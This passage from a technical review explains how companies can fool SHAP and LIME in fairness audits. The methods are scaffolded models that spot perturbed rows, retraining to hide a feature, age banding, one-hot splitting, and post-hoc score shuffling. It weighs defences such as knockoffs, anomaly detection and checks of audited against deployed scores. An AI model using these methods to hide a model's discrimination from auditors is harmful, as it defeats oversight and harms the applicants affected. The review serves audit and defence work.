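In the two-group audit, suppose the biased model returns 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. Without the attack, the global value of the sensitive feature is −1. With ten columns and a foil unrelated to group membership, the attack gives each column a value of about −0.1. The values still sum to the demographic parity difference. If the two groups are equal in size and the foil also splits the population evenly, the sensitive feature's bar on an ordinary bar chart falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the foil's rises from zero to about 0.45. A real classifier makes mistakes, which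 blurs this pattern. But an auditor has reason to look more closely if clearly irrelevant columns all have values similar to the sensitive feature's.

### What the experiments counted

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, on the Communities data used in the selection experiments, and on German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models used only race in the first two cases and only gender in the third. For COMPAS and Communities, the researchers added one or two random columns as foils. With two foils, the harmless model returned 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For German Credit, the foil was an existing column that gives the loan payment as a percentage of income.

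They built each model on 90% of the rows, explained the remaining 10% with Kernel SHAP, and counted how often the sensitive feature ranked first by local value. The "before" figure follows from the design, because SHAP gives zero to every column that a model ignores. The last column shows how often the combined model's prediction matched the biased model's on held-out real rows.

| Data set | Foils | Sensitive feature first, before | Sensitive feature first, after | Same prediction as the biased model |
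|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 16% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 100% | 33% | Not given separately |
| Communities | 1 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Communities | 2 | 100% | 29% | Not given separately |
| German Credit | 1 | 100% | 15% | 80% |

Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker results with two foils to SHAP's sum property. When no single column accounts for the harmless model's output, SHAP spreads the credit over several, and the sensitive feature ranks first more often.

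The 75% agreement on Communities means that about half of the real communities went to the harmless model by mistake, because a model that follows a random foil agrees with the biased model half the time by chance. An attack with that error rate removes much of the bias the company wanted to preserve. The error rate isn't inherent in the method, though. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack and found 97% to 99% agreement on Communities, 91% to 93% on COMPAS and 83% on German Credit.

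The classifier doesn't have to be very good to change SHAP explanations. Slack and colleagues varied its F1 score, which combines the share of artificial rows it catches with the share of flagged rows that are artificial, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On COMPAS, SHAP explanations began to change at a score of about 0.45, though only a very accurate classifier hid race completely. LIME explanations didn't fail until the score reached about 0.8, but then failed almost entirely.

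The experiments favoured the attack in one respect, because the background consisted of ten k-means cluster centres and the classifier had trained on hybrids made from them. Hybrids of two real rows are probably harder to recognise, particularly when the rows are similar. Using 5 or 15 centres at test time made no difference, and an all-zero background made the attack stronger.

These figures all count local explanations, and how often a feature ranks first doesn't determine its global SHAP value. If race keeps a large local value in 16% of rows, those rows may contribute more to its mean absolute SHAP value than the other 84% combined. The counts also ignore sign, so they don't directly measure the signed value in a two-group audit. They do show that the attack works on most individual rows, so the average probably falls a lot. The calculation for a perfect classifier also suggests this,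 but the paper doesn't measure a global SHAP value.

### Retraining a network to hide a feature

A company can also alter a single model instead of switching between two versions. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) take a trained neural network and continue training it with an added penalty. The penalty grows with the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the sensitive column, which is how fast the error changes when that column changes slightly. They report that this lowers the column's importance under many popular explanation methods at once, with little loss of accuracy, and can mask a model's discriminatory use of the column.

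The method requires a model with gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to tree ensembles. It doesn't need a classifier or knowledge of how a particular explainer creates its rows.

A low SHAP value for such a model can mean different things, depending on how the network produces it. For a yes-or-no column, SHAP measures the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1, which can be large even if the gradient is small at both values. If the SHAP value falls along with the gradient, the network may have switched to correlated columns, as the census model of Begley and colleagues did. In that case the low value is correct, and there is no error for more realistic hybrids to fix.

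### Drawing replacement values from similar rows

Against scaffolding, an obvious remedy is to make the artificial rows harder to recognise. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, do this by giving more weight to background rows that resemble the explained row. Background row z gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

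where D is the distance between the two rows in the columns that SHAP is about to replace, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight declines with distance. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary SHAP. A small one replaces each value with a similar value, so a tall man's height gives way to another tall person's. Changing the bandwidth only changes the weights, so an analyst can try many settings without running the model again.

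In the running example, the explained row is (0,0) and the background contains (1,0) and (1,1) in equal numbers. As the bandwidth shrinks, the nearer row (1,0) gets nearly all the weight whenever SHAP replaces the ordinary feature u. In the limit, the off-distribution row (0,1) drops out of the calculation, so the company can no longer influence the explanation by returning a convenient output there. The sensitive feature s then gets an attribution of −0.4 and u gets 0.

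Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate real rows from hybrids made this way. The classifiers failed when the bandwidth was small. This is useful evidence because they were tested on the repaired method, not just ordinary SHAP. The researchers also reproduced the scaffolding attack on COMPAS and explained ten randomly chosen people with a bandwidth of 0.5. The foil had no effect on the new explanations, and race received a larger share of the total than under Kernel SHAP. Ten people are too few to estimate how often the repair would fail.

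The repair also changes the baseline for a SHAP value. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained the prediction for a hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value because warm days bring more rentals than average. With a small bandwidth, the value was negative because, among hot days, extra heat reduces rentals. Both values are correct, but a standard global explanation reports only the comparison with the average. After the repair, the values sum to the difference between the prediction and a local average, so they no longer divide the demographic parity difference among the features. In the running example, the value of s is −0.4 instead of −0.3 even though the model is honest.

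Whoever computes the values also has to choose the bandwidth and the distance measure. If there are background rows arbitrarily close to the explained one, all the values shrink towards zero as the bandwidth does. Where data are sparse, a small bandwidth gives weight to only a few rows, which makes the estimates noisy. Ordinary distances also become less meaningful in tables with many columns. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values over a range of bandwidths, which would also make it harder for a company to report only the setting that suits it.

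Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, instead take the values for the explainer's rows from a data generator trained to imitate the training data. They test three kinds of generator, based on a neural autoencoder, a radial-basis-function network and tree ensembles, and report that better sampling makes both LIME and SHAP more robust to the scaffolding attack.

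The protection depends on the generator. If it reproduces each column but misses the link between height, weight and BMI, the classifier can still detect the generated rows. Even perfect background rows aren't enough if SHAP mixes their values freely with those of the explained row, as the two real people at the start of this section illustrate. The generated values also have to fit the values that SHAP keeps from the explained row.

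### Looking for the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer use the abrupt change between the two models as evidence against the company. Their auditor first collects realistic rows independently and records the model's decisions on them. For any new row, the auditor finds its 15 nearest neighbours among these and measures how well the new decision fits theirs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

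In the experiments, d_same was the largest distance to a neighbour with the same decision, and d_other was the largest distance to one with a different decision. If d_same is 3 and d_other is 1, the score is 0.25, which means the decision is unusual for its surroundings. If no neighbour has the same decision, the score is 0.

To detect an attack, the auditor computes scores for real rows and for SHAP's hybrids and compares the two distributions. The gap should be large if the model follows one rule on real rows and another on hybrids. These were the gaps for SHAP:

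| Data set | Honest model | Attack with one foil | Attack with two foils |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | Not tested |
| Communities | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated the honest models from the attacked ones. LIME's rows are less realistic, so honest models also produced a gap on them, and only thresholds of 0.11 to 0.12 worked. The tests cover three honest models, all simple rules, and Carmichael and Scheirer found the working thresholds in those same tests. An honest boosted-tree model may give quite different decisions to similar people, so an auditor would need to know what gap is normal for such models before relying on these thresholds.

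The auditor can also use the same score to repair an explanation, by discarding hybrids that score below a threshold and generating new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the resulting ranking matched the features that the biased model used, on a scale where higher is better. On German Credit, the attack had lowered this measure from 0.24 to 0.12 for SHAP, and the repair raised it to 0.27. On COMPAS, the attack had lowered it only from 0.29 to 0.24, and the repair raised it to 0.28 with one foil and 0.26 with two.

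The auditor needs realistic rows that the company didn't supply, which may be expensive or impossible to get. A small set may be enough, since the method performed almost as well on COMPAS when Carmichael and Scheirer used only 10% of the data. The method also needs many queries, and a burst of strange ones could alert the company, so they recommend spreading the queries out. They didn't test the method on a company that gives the harmless answers only some of the time, which should be harder to detect.

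An auditor can supplement the detector with a simpler test, changing only the sensitive value in real rows and comparing the outputs. Many of the altered rows will be as plausible as the originals, so a classifier that sends them to the harmless model risks sending real rows there too. The test is weaker when other columns reveal the sensitive value, for example when a record lists someone as a wife.

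### Conditioning on the values that SHAP keeps

In principle, observational SHAP prevents this attack because it takes absent values only from matching real rows, so a correct calculation never uses the model's output on an impossible row. In the earlier population, half the rows are at (0,0) and a quarter each are at (1,0) and (1,1). If the company raises the output on the nonexistent row (0,1) from 0.6 to 1.0, the interventional value of s for someone at (0,0) moves from −0.15 to −0.10, while the observational value stays at about −0.17.

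Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) put this difference in general terms in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They prove upper limits on how much such explanations can change when the input or the model changes. If a company replaces model f with model f′, the limit for SHAP values is

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2\;\le\;2\sqrt d\;\max_r\,|f(r)-f'(r)|$$

The left side is the distance between the two lists of local values. The factor 2 arises because each credit is a difference between two outputs, both of which may change. The maximum covers every possible row, including hybrids, for interventional SHAP, but only rows that can occur in the data for observational SHAP. A perfect scaffolded model agrees with the biased model on every row that can occur, so the limit for observational SHAP is zero and the attack doesn't change the local values. For interventional SHAP,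 the two models may differ by 1 on a hybrid. With ten columns, the limit is then about 6.3, which allows almost any change in the local values.

They show that similar people get similar explanations if the model's output changes slowly from one row to the next. For observational SHAP, the typical replacement values must also change slowly. Training a smoother model therefore makes explanations more stable, which helps an honest developer more than an auditor checking a dishonest one.

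But observational SHAP gives credit to unused features that are correlated with used ones, which is a serious drawback in this kind of audit. In the earlier case of two identical columns, s gets half the credit although the model returns u, so a company could fail the audit even if its model ignores the sensitive column.

There are practical difficulties too. In the two-group audit, no background row shares the explained row's value of s, so the auditor would have to use a common background for both groups. The auditor would also have to estimate typical replacement values for every set of features that SHAP keeps, and with 12 columns there are over 4,000 sets. A poor estimate can reintroduce impossible rows.

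### Knockoffs

*Unfooling SHAP and SAGE* (Blesch, Wright and Watson, 2023) avoids the thousands of separate estimates by using knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic companion to a real row. Swapping any set of columns between the row and its companion must leave the joint distribution of the two unchanged, and the generator must not use the outcome. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select variables. They compare a feature's importance with that of its knockoff, which lets them control the proportion of false discoveries (*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, 2023).

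Under the swapping rule, if absent values come from the row's own knockoff, every hybrid has the same distribution as a real row, whichever features SHAP keeps. A classifier then can't tell hybrids from real rows, and one generator works for every set of kept features.

The repair also applies to SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), a global measure. SAGE divides a model's predictive power over a whole data set among its features, whereas SHAP divides individual predictions. Blesch and colleagues used knockoffs with both methods and report that this protected explanations against adversarial attacks in experiments on real and simulated data. Most other repairs for SHAP have been tested only on local values.

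In practice, knockoffs are approximations because nobody knows the exact distribution of a real table. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) says that they follow the original distribution only under certain conditions and are unlikely to prevent extrapolation in most realistic cases.

Even exact knockoffs can hide a model's use of a sensitive feature s. If s and another feature u are equal in every real row, swapping only s with its knockoff must keep them equal, so the knockoff must equal s. SHAP then replaces s with an identical value and gives it a SHAP value of zero, even if s is the only feature the model uses. Strong but imperfect correlation forces knockoffs to stay close to the originals, which tends to reduce the SHAP values. The local values also sum to the difference between a row's prediction and the average prediction on its knockoffs, so they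 don't divide the demographic parity difference among the features either.

### Two recent tests

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) try to make the explanation more robust by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to weak classifiers with SHAP's more gradual failure against strong ones. On COMPAS, the only data set they used, they first reproduced the results of Slack and colleagues almost exactly. They report that the product identified race with an accuracy above 0.8 until the attacker's classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.75, after which performance declined gradually.

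The main weakness of this test, which Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacks targeted either LIME or SHAP, and none targeted the product of the two. An attacker could also exploit the multiplication by making one of the values zero. In one COMPAS explanation from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed race's LIME coefficient from −0.42 to 0, which would make the product zero whatever its SHAP value. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplication partly by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values are often negative. Two negative values have a positive product, so the result no longer shows the direction of an effect. Unlike SHAP values, the products also don't sum to a difference in predictions.

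*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) creates no artificial rows, so a scaffolded model has no hybrids to detect and treat differently. The method records the model's outputs on real rows and fits a simpler model that predicts those outputs as a sum of separate contributions from the features. During fitting, it repeatedly hides random sets of features so that each contribution reflects how much its feature reveals about the output on average.

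They reproduced the scaffolding experiments and counted which feature ranked first. These are the results for the models built to fool SHAP:

| Data set | Foils | Explained rows | Sensitive feature first, SHAP | Foil first, SHAP | Sensitive feature first, Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 618 | 1.9% | 90.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 618 | 35.0% | 41.2% | 100% |
| Communities | 1 | 200 | 4.0% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
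| Communities | 2 | 200 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| German Credit | 1 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the SHAP figures differ considerably from the original ones. On Communities with two foils, race now ranked first in 1% of rows, compared with 29% in the experiments of Slack and colleagues. A single published figure therefore gives only a rough idea of how strong the attack is. These row counts are also different from global SHAP values. On COMPAS with two foils, race came first in 35.0% of rows and the individual foils in 18.9% and 22.3%, so race could still have the longest bar on a global chart.

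Rule of Thumb did much better than SHAP, but the test was easy. The sensitive feature alone determined the biased models' decisions, so it was also the best predictor of them. Rawal and colleagues measure how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. They even apply the method to columns that the model never receives, such as race and gender attached to CVs after a language model has screened them. In the simulated hiring process of Laberge and colleagues, sex could get a high score simply because it predicts height and muscle mass. The method can help an auditor find a disparity that deserves attention, but it can't test the company's claim that the model ignores the sensitive column.

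### Why these repairs don't help against selected rows

The published tests of neighbourhood sampling, data generators, anomaly detection, knockoffs, SHLIME and Rule of Thumb all concern models that behave differently on artificial rows, so they don't show whether any of these methods withstands a biased choice of background rows.

There is little reason to expect these defences to work against the selection attack of Laberge and colleagues. The attack leaves the model unaltered, so an anomaly detector has no change in behaviour to detect. Generators and knockoffs are fitted to the rows the company supplies. If the company raises the share of rows with u = 1 from 50% to 80%, about 80% of the synthetic rows will have u = 1 too. Rule of Thumb also fits its contributions to the supplied rows. Neighbourhood sampling can only reweight those rows. If the company supplies only (1,1) rows in the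 running example, s gets −0.20 at every bandwidth, just as in ordinary SHAP.

The anomaly detector requires realistic rows that the auditor collected independently. If those rows fairly represent the background group, the auditor can use them as the background, so the company has no rows to select.

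## Changes to feature encoding and to the reported scores

Even when an auditor draws the rows independently and queries the company's real model, the company's code still converts each person's record into the model's input columns, and the company reports the scores. Changing either step can alter a SHAP explanation without changing the fitted model.

### Replacing ages with age bands

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues study the first step. Their audit scenario resembles that of Laberge and colleagues, except that the model's vendor processes the data before handing it over. The vendor wants to hide that its model relies on age, so it sorts ages into bands and replaces each age with a typical value for its band. Analysts often do this for legitimate reasons.

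Suppose a lender's model takes 0.4 off the score of anyone under 35, and a quarter of the population is under 35. With the whole population as background, a 30-year-old applicant's SHAP value for age is −0.3, because she loses 0.4 and the average person loses 0.1. The lender now replaces every age below 50 with 40 and every higher age with 60 before running SHAP. Nobody in the processed data is under 35, so age gets a value of zero for everyone. On a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values for the whole population, age falls from 0.15 to zero, although the deployed model still penalises young applicants.

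Hwang and colleagues limit the distortion with a fidelity constraint. An explanation counts as faithful if its SHAP values still add up to a score that leads to the original model's decision, and fidelity is the share of people with faithful explanations. The constraint preserves decisions but allows the scores to change. If the lender approves only scores above 0.7, an explanation that adds up to 0.6 counts as faithful for the applicant whose real score is 0.2, because she would be refused at either score.

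The experiments use XGBoost models and two sets of 2018 survey records from Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 people and 8 features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. The vendor searches for band boundaries that push age as far down the importance ranking as possible while keeping fidelity at least as high as with bands of equal width. The search runs for 300 trials and uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of computation.

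The search usually pushed age further down than equal-width bands did. The advantage over unprocessed ages was largest with few bands, but so was the loss of fidelity. With two bands, 88.6% of explanations on ACS Income were faithful, so about one person in nine got an explanation that pointed to the wrong decision. With seven bands, fidelity was 94.6% on ACS Income and 97.4% on ACS Public Coverage.

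In the local explanation for one person in ACS Income, grouping age into 12 equal-width bands lowered its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. In separate tests, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people, and where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

Age's average importance across everyone, however, rose with the number of bands, because finer bands give the model more information about age. Among people for whom age ranked first, the average SHAP value stayed about the same regardless of the number of bands. An auditor therefore can't infer the change in a global explanation from the largest local changes. Many of the paper's results are average ranks rather than SHAP values, and none is a signed global value from a two-group audit.

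It also matters whether the model stayed fixed. In the separate tests, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each encoding, so the shifts of up to 20 places may partly reflect real differences between models. The paper describes the attack itself inconsistently. In its description of the experiments, the vendor trains the model on original ages and then keeps it fixed, but in its formal definition, the model is always trained on the banded feature. A model trained only on bands can't distinguish ages within a band, so a lower SHAP value for age may be correct.

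Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the model fixed and verified this. He trained a random forest on the Adult census data, grouped ages into bands before passing them to the forest, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people each time. With three equal-width bands, the median change in the SHAP value of age was 0.0215, about 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP with a different random seed. With ten bands, it was 0.0012, about three times the change from a rerun. The rank of age hardly changed, with a median shift of 1.5 places for three equal-width bands and zero for every other banding he compared.

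Patel's smaller rank changes are consistent with the attack results, because he used standard bands and didn't search for damaging ones. They suggest that ordinary banding of one feature is unlikely to greatly change a ranking, even when it changes the size of the SHAP values.

Patel also proves that banding in front of a fixed model gives exactly the same SHAP values as explaining banded rows against banded background rows. The vendor has in effect altered both sets of rows, and the auditor can detect this because the model's outputs on the processed rows will differ from the real people's scores. The differences can be small. In Patel's tests, the median change in predicted probability was between 0.0004 and 0.0052, and overall predictive performance barely fell. Changes of that size would probably pass a test on the distribution of 200 outputs, but a person-by-person comparison would show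 them if the scores have enough decimal places.

### Splitting a feature into several columns

Many models need numeric inputs, so developers often use one-hot encoding for a categorical feature such as race. This gives each category its own column, with 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. SHAP then treats every column as a separate feature and may spread the credit for race over several of them.

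Suppose a population has four equally common racial groups, A to D, and a model adds 0.4 to the score of anyone in group A or B. With the whole population as background, the columns for C and D get SHAP values of zero for every person because the model doesn't use them.

| Person's group | Share of population | Column A | Column B | Sum for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
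| B | 1/4 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C or D | 1/2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Average ignoring sign | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If income has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.18 and two race columns have 0.15 each, income comes first on the chart, even though race as a whole has a value of 0.20 and should come first. Adding the two race bars gives 0.30, which is too high because the columns' SHAP values partly cancel for people in groups A and B. The analyst has to add each person's signed values across the columns before taking absolute values and averaging. For signed global values, the analyst can add the columns' averages, because the order of adding and averaging makes no difference.

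Hwang and colleagues add the race columns together, so splitting doesn't explain their low values for race. But ACS Income has only eight features, so age could move 20 places only if the indicator columns of other categorical features were ranked separately. A feature's rank therefore depends partly on how many columns the developer splits the other features into.

The vendor can also merge categories, which summing can't reverse. When Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, the importance of race on ACS Public Coverage fell close to zero, with a fidelity of 98%. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that merging weakened it. It is unclear what input a fixed model would receive for a merged category that was not in its training data.

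When they compared one race with all others in retrained models, the local and average results again differed. In the comparison of White people with everyone else, the average SHAP value of race fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. In the comparison of Asian people with everyone else, both the average and the number of such people fell sharply, but the average SHAP value of race was higher than before among the few people for whom race still ranked first.

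### When adding up the columns goes wrong

Even adding signed values in the right order doesn't always recover the credit that race would get as a single player. For observational SHAP, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the sum equals the single-player credit if the model adds a separate contribution for each group of columns and the groups are statistically independent. For interventional SHAP, the first condition is enough, because the method ignores correlation.

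The sum can fail when several columns of one feature interact with another feature. Suppose there are only two racial groups, A and B, and an ordinary feature u. The explained person is in group A with u = 1, and the background person is in group B with u = 0. SHAP switches the two race columns separately, so it creates artificial people who belong to both groups or to neither. Suppose also that two models both return 0.6 for real members of A with u = 1 and 0 for all other real people. For the artificial people with u = 1, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 0.6. For those with u = 0, both return 0.

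| Attribution | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Race, as the sum of two columns | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| u, with race in two columns | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Race, as a single player | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| u, with race as a single player | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two models give the same output as each other for every real person, but the summed SHAP value of race is twice as large for one model as for the other. A company could deliberately choose the outputs for impossible people, as it does with a wrapped model. In this example, a grouped attribution, which switches all the columns of a feature together, never uses those outputs.

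*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) says it is a common misconception that the interventional SHAP values of encoded columns can be added up to get the value of the original feature. It recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orderings in which the members of a group stay together. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for observational SHAP and proves that treating the indicator columns as one player gives the same value as the original category.

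How much this matters depends on the data. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest on four categorical features from the Adult data and explained its predictions for 5,000 people. Switching from summed to grouped values changed the ranking of features for 10% of them. In one example, education was important by the summed values but not by the grouped ones. These are also local rankings, so the global ranking may have changed less.

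The simplest way to get grouped attributions is to run SHAP on the raw columns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does this by including the preprocessing code in the function that SHAP explains. SHAP switches the original race value, and the code then converts it into a valid set of indicator columns. In Patel's study, the forest received 106 columns but SHAP switched only 12. He also avoided k-means averages as background rows, because averaging category codes could produce a person with no occupation.

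An auditor should therefore ask for the raw columns and the preprocessing code as well as the model. The auditor can then see which categories were merged and whether the deployed model receives exact ages or bands. If the deployed system also uses bands, SHAP values computed on raw ages will correctly reflect the banding, but if it uses exact ages, an explanation based on banded ages doesn't describe the deployed system.

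### Reassigning scores after prediction

*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes an attack that alters the scores and leaves the feature columns unchanged. The attacker is a broker who hosts someone else's model and can see users' inputs but not the training data. The original model does not use the protected feature. The broker adds a step that collects and sorts the scores for a batch of people, then reassigns them to favor one group.

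They describe three versions. Dominance gives all the highest scores to men, keeping the order within each sex. Swapping goes down the list once and exchanges the scores of a woman and the man directly below her. Mixing tosses a coin for each score in turn. On heads, the next man gets it, and on tails, whichever candidate originally scored higher does. For four applicants, the first two work like this:

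| Applicant | Original score | After Swapping | After Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First man | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second woman | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second man | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Yuan and Dasgupta claim that exact Shapley values can never detect such attacks. When sex is absent, SHAP averages the outputs over a batch of rows with different sexes, and reassigning scores within the batch doesn't change the average. When sex is present, every row in the batch has the same sex, so the broker has nobody to favour and leaves the scores unchanged. In both cases the average is the same as the original model's, so sex gets zero credit.

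This requires the broker to reassign scores only within the batch that SHAP averages, and to return the original score whenever a batch contains one row or only one sex. These conditions limit the claim because, when all the features are present, SHAP gets the first woman's original score of 0.9. Her SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between 0.9 and the average, although she receives 0.6 after Dominance. The values are correct for the original model but leave out the 0.3 she lost because of her sex.

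A standard SHAP value explains a function that gives each row one score. Here a person's score depends on who else is in the batch, so the argument doesn't show that Shapley values would miss a fixed rule that lowers women's scores. They would attribute the effect of such a rule to sex.

Yuan and Dasgupta themselves show how the sum property can expose the attack. In a linear model, they calculate the ordinary features' values from the coefficients and require all the values to account for the altered score. What remains goes to the protected feature p:

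$$\phi_p(x)=f'(x)-f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the original score and f′(x) is the altered one. The first woman gets −0.3 for sex after Dominance. The values for sex average zero over all four applicants because the total of the scores hasn't changed. But they average −0.2 for women and +0.2 for men, so an auditor who compares the groups would see a difference of 0.4.

The standard SHAP software also detected some attacks, probably because it sends rows from several averages to the model in one batch. The reassignment then moves scores between averages that should stay separate.

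On admissions data for 500 students, the attribution of the protected feature, research experience, grew as the attacks became stronger. A single pass of Swapping left it near zero in SHAP and LIME, though the linear calculation detected it. With Mixing at a heads probability of 0.5, SHAP gave research experience a significant attribution and LIME gave it almost none. The paper treats this setting as unbiased and credits LIME with stability. But under the algorithm's rules, heads always favours one group and tails favours neither, so the setting is biased and LIME missed it.

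On diabetes data for 520 patients, the researchers applied different attacks to the top and bottom halves of the score list. They imagined an auditor who rejects a model if a protected feature ranks in the top ten or has an attribution above 0.05. This auditor would catch only the attack that combined Dominance in the top half with Mixing in the bottom half. When the attacks used age as well as sex, the attribution of sex fell and that of age rose, so an auditor should examine both.

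On German Credit, Dominance made gender the top feature for 67.1% of people when it reassigned scores among all applicants, but for only 1.7% when it reassigned scores among the top 15%. SHAP may be right in the second case, since most people's scores no longer depended on gender. But if the lender approves only the top 15%, those are the scores that matter. A global average over all applicants dilutes the effect, so an auditor should also explain the scores of people near the approval threshold.

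### Near-zero values for the protected feature

In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) use what they call identity re-association attacks, which make many small random swaps of scores. One method goes down the ranked list several times and, wherever a woman is directly above a man, swaps their scores with a set probability. The other can swap a woman's score with that of a man a few places lower. They report that the attacks move fairness metrics towards their ideal values and leave the protected feature with effectively no SHAP attribution.

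The evidence for the SHAP result is limited. The charts of near-zero values cover only the diabetes data, with a test set of about 104 patients. The paper gives fairness results for German Credit but no SHAP chart. It also doesn't establish how SHAP obtained altered scores. SHAP needs an output for every hybrid row, while the attack as described produces a list of scores for real people. If SHAP queried the original model for the hybrids, a near-zero value would not reflect the altered scores. If the attack ran again on each batch of hybrids, the result might reflect the same averaging that Yuan and Dasgupta exploit. A convincing test would specify the function that SHAP queried and show that each person's SHAP values add up to the altered score.

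The fairness results are mixed. The table gives the range across the settings that Khan and Khan tried. Equal odds averages the differences between the groups' true-positive rates and between their false-positive rates. Zero is ideal for both measures.

| Data and model | Demographic parity difference, before | After | Equal odds difference, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.26 to 0.00 |
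| Diabetes, neural network | 0.54 | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| German Credit, neural network | −0.06 | −0.14 to −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.11 to −0.01 |

This pattern makes sense because both methods always move women down the list, which reduces the demographic parity difference only if women start with the higher rate of positive predictions. They seem to in the first three rows. The neural network on German Credit apparently favoured men already, and five of the six settings made the disparity worse.

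On the diabetes data, the groups' rates of positive predictions became more similar, but equal odds mostly got worse. With logistic regression, the difference between the groups' true positive rates went from 0.09 to as low as −0.13. This is a serious problem if doctors use the scores, because the exchanges lower some women's risk scores whether or not they have diabetes.

Whether patients would ever receive these scores is unclear. Khan and Khan allow the attacker to be a distributor of the model or someone who controls only the logging or reporting of its scores. They use the reassigned scores to calculate fairness metrics and SHAP values, but don't describe a deployment. The two cases have very different consequences:

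| Scores people receive | Scores the auditor examines | What the audit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | Fairness metrics are accurate; the explanation can be too, if SHAP queries the whole system, including the alteration |
| Original | Altered | A level of fairness that people don't experience |
| Altered | Original | An accurate explanation of scores that people don't receive |

In the first case, an improvement in demographic parity is real, even if the method is objectionable. In the other two, the deception is that the audited scores differ from the deployed ones, which no improvement to SHAP alone can reveal.

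### Comparing audited and deployed scores

The auditor needs the scores that identified people received, preferably from the people themselves or from decision records that the company can't edit. The auditor then has to match each person's audited score with their deployed score. Comparing the distributions of scores isn't enough, because reassignment leaves the complete list of scores unchanged.

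The auditor can make a second comparison using the sum property. For each person, the baseline prediction plus the SHAP values should equal the deployed score, apart from approximation error, when both are on the same output scale. In the age-band example, the explanation adds up to 0.6, but the applicant received 0.2. In the shuffling example, it adds up to 0.9, but the first woman received 0.6. The auditor can make this check without knowing how the company made its changes, but a global chart alone isn't enough because differences between people can cancel out.

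To test whether a score depends on the batch, the auditor sends the same row alone, then with different sets of other rows, and checks whether the score changes. The first woman would get 0.9 alone and 0.6 with the other three applicants. Yuan and Dasgupta point out that an attacker could remember earlier queries and adjust later answers, so the auditor should vary the order and, if possible, use separate accounts. A system can also fail this test without any attack. If it ranks applicants against one another, its scores have to depend on the batch, and the auditor then needs to explain the ranking of a whole group.

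The number of people the auditor must check depends on how often the company alters scores. Yuan and Dasgupta suggest that an attacker might act only once in a thousand times. If the company altered one score in a thousand, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of finding an altered score.
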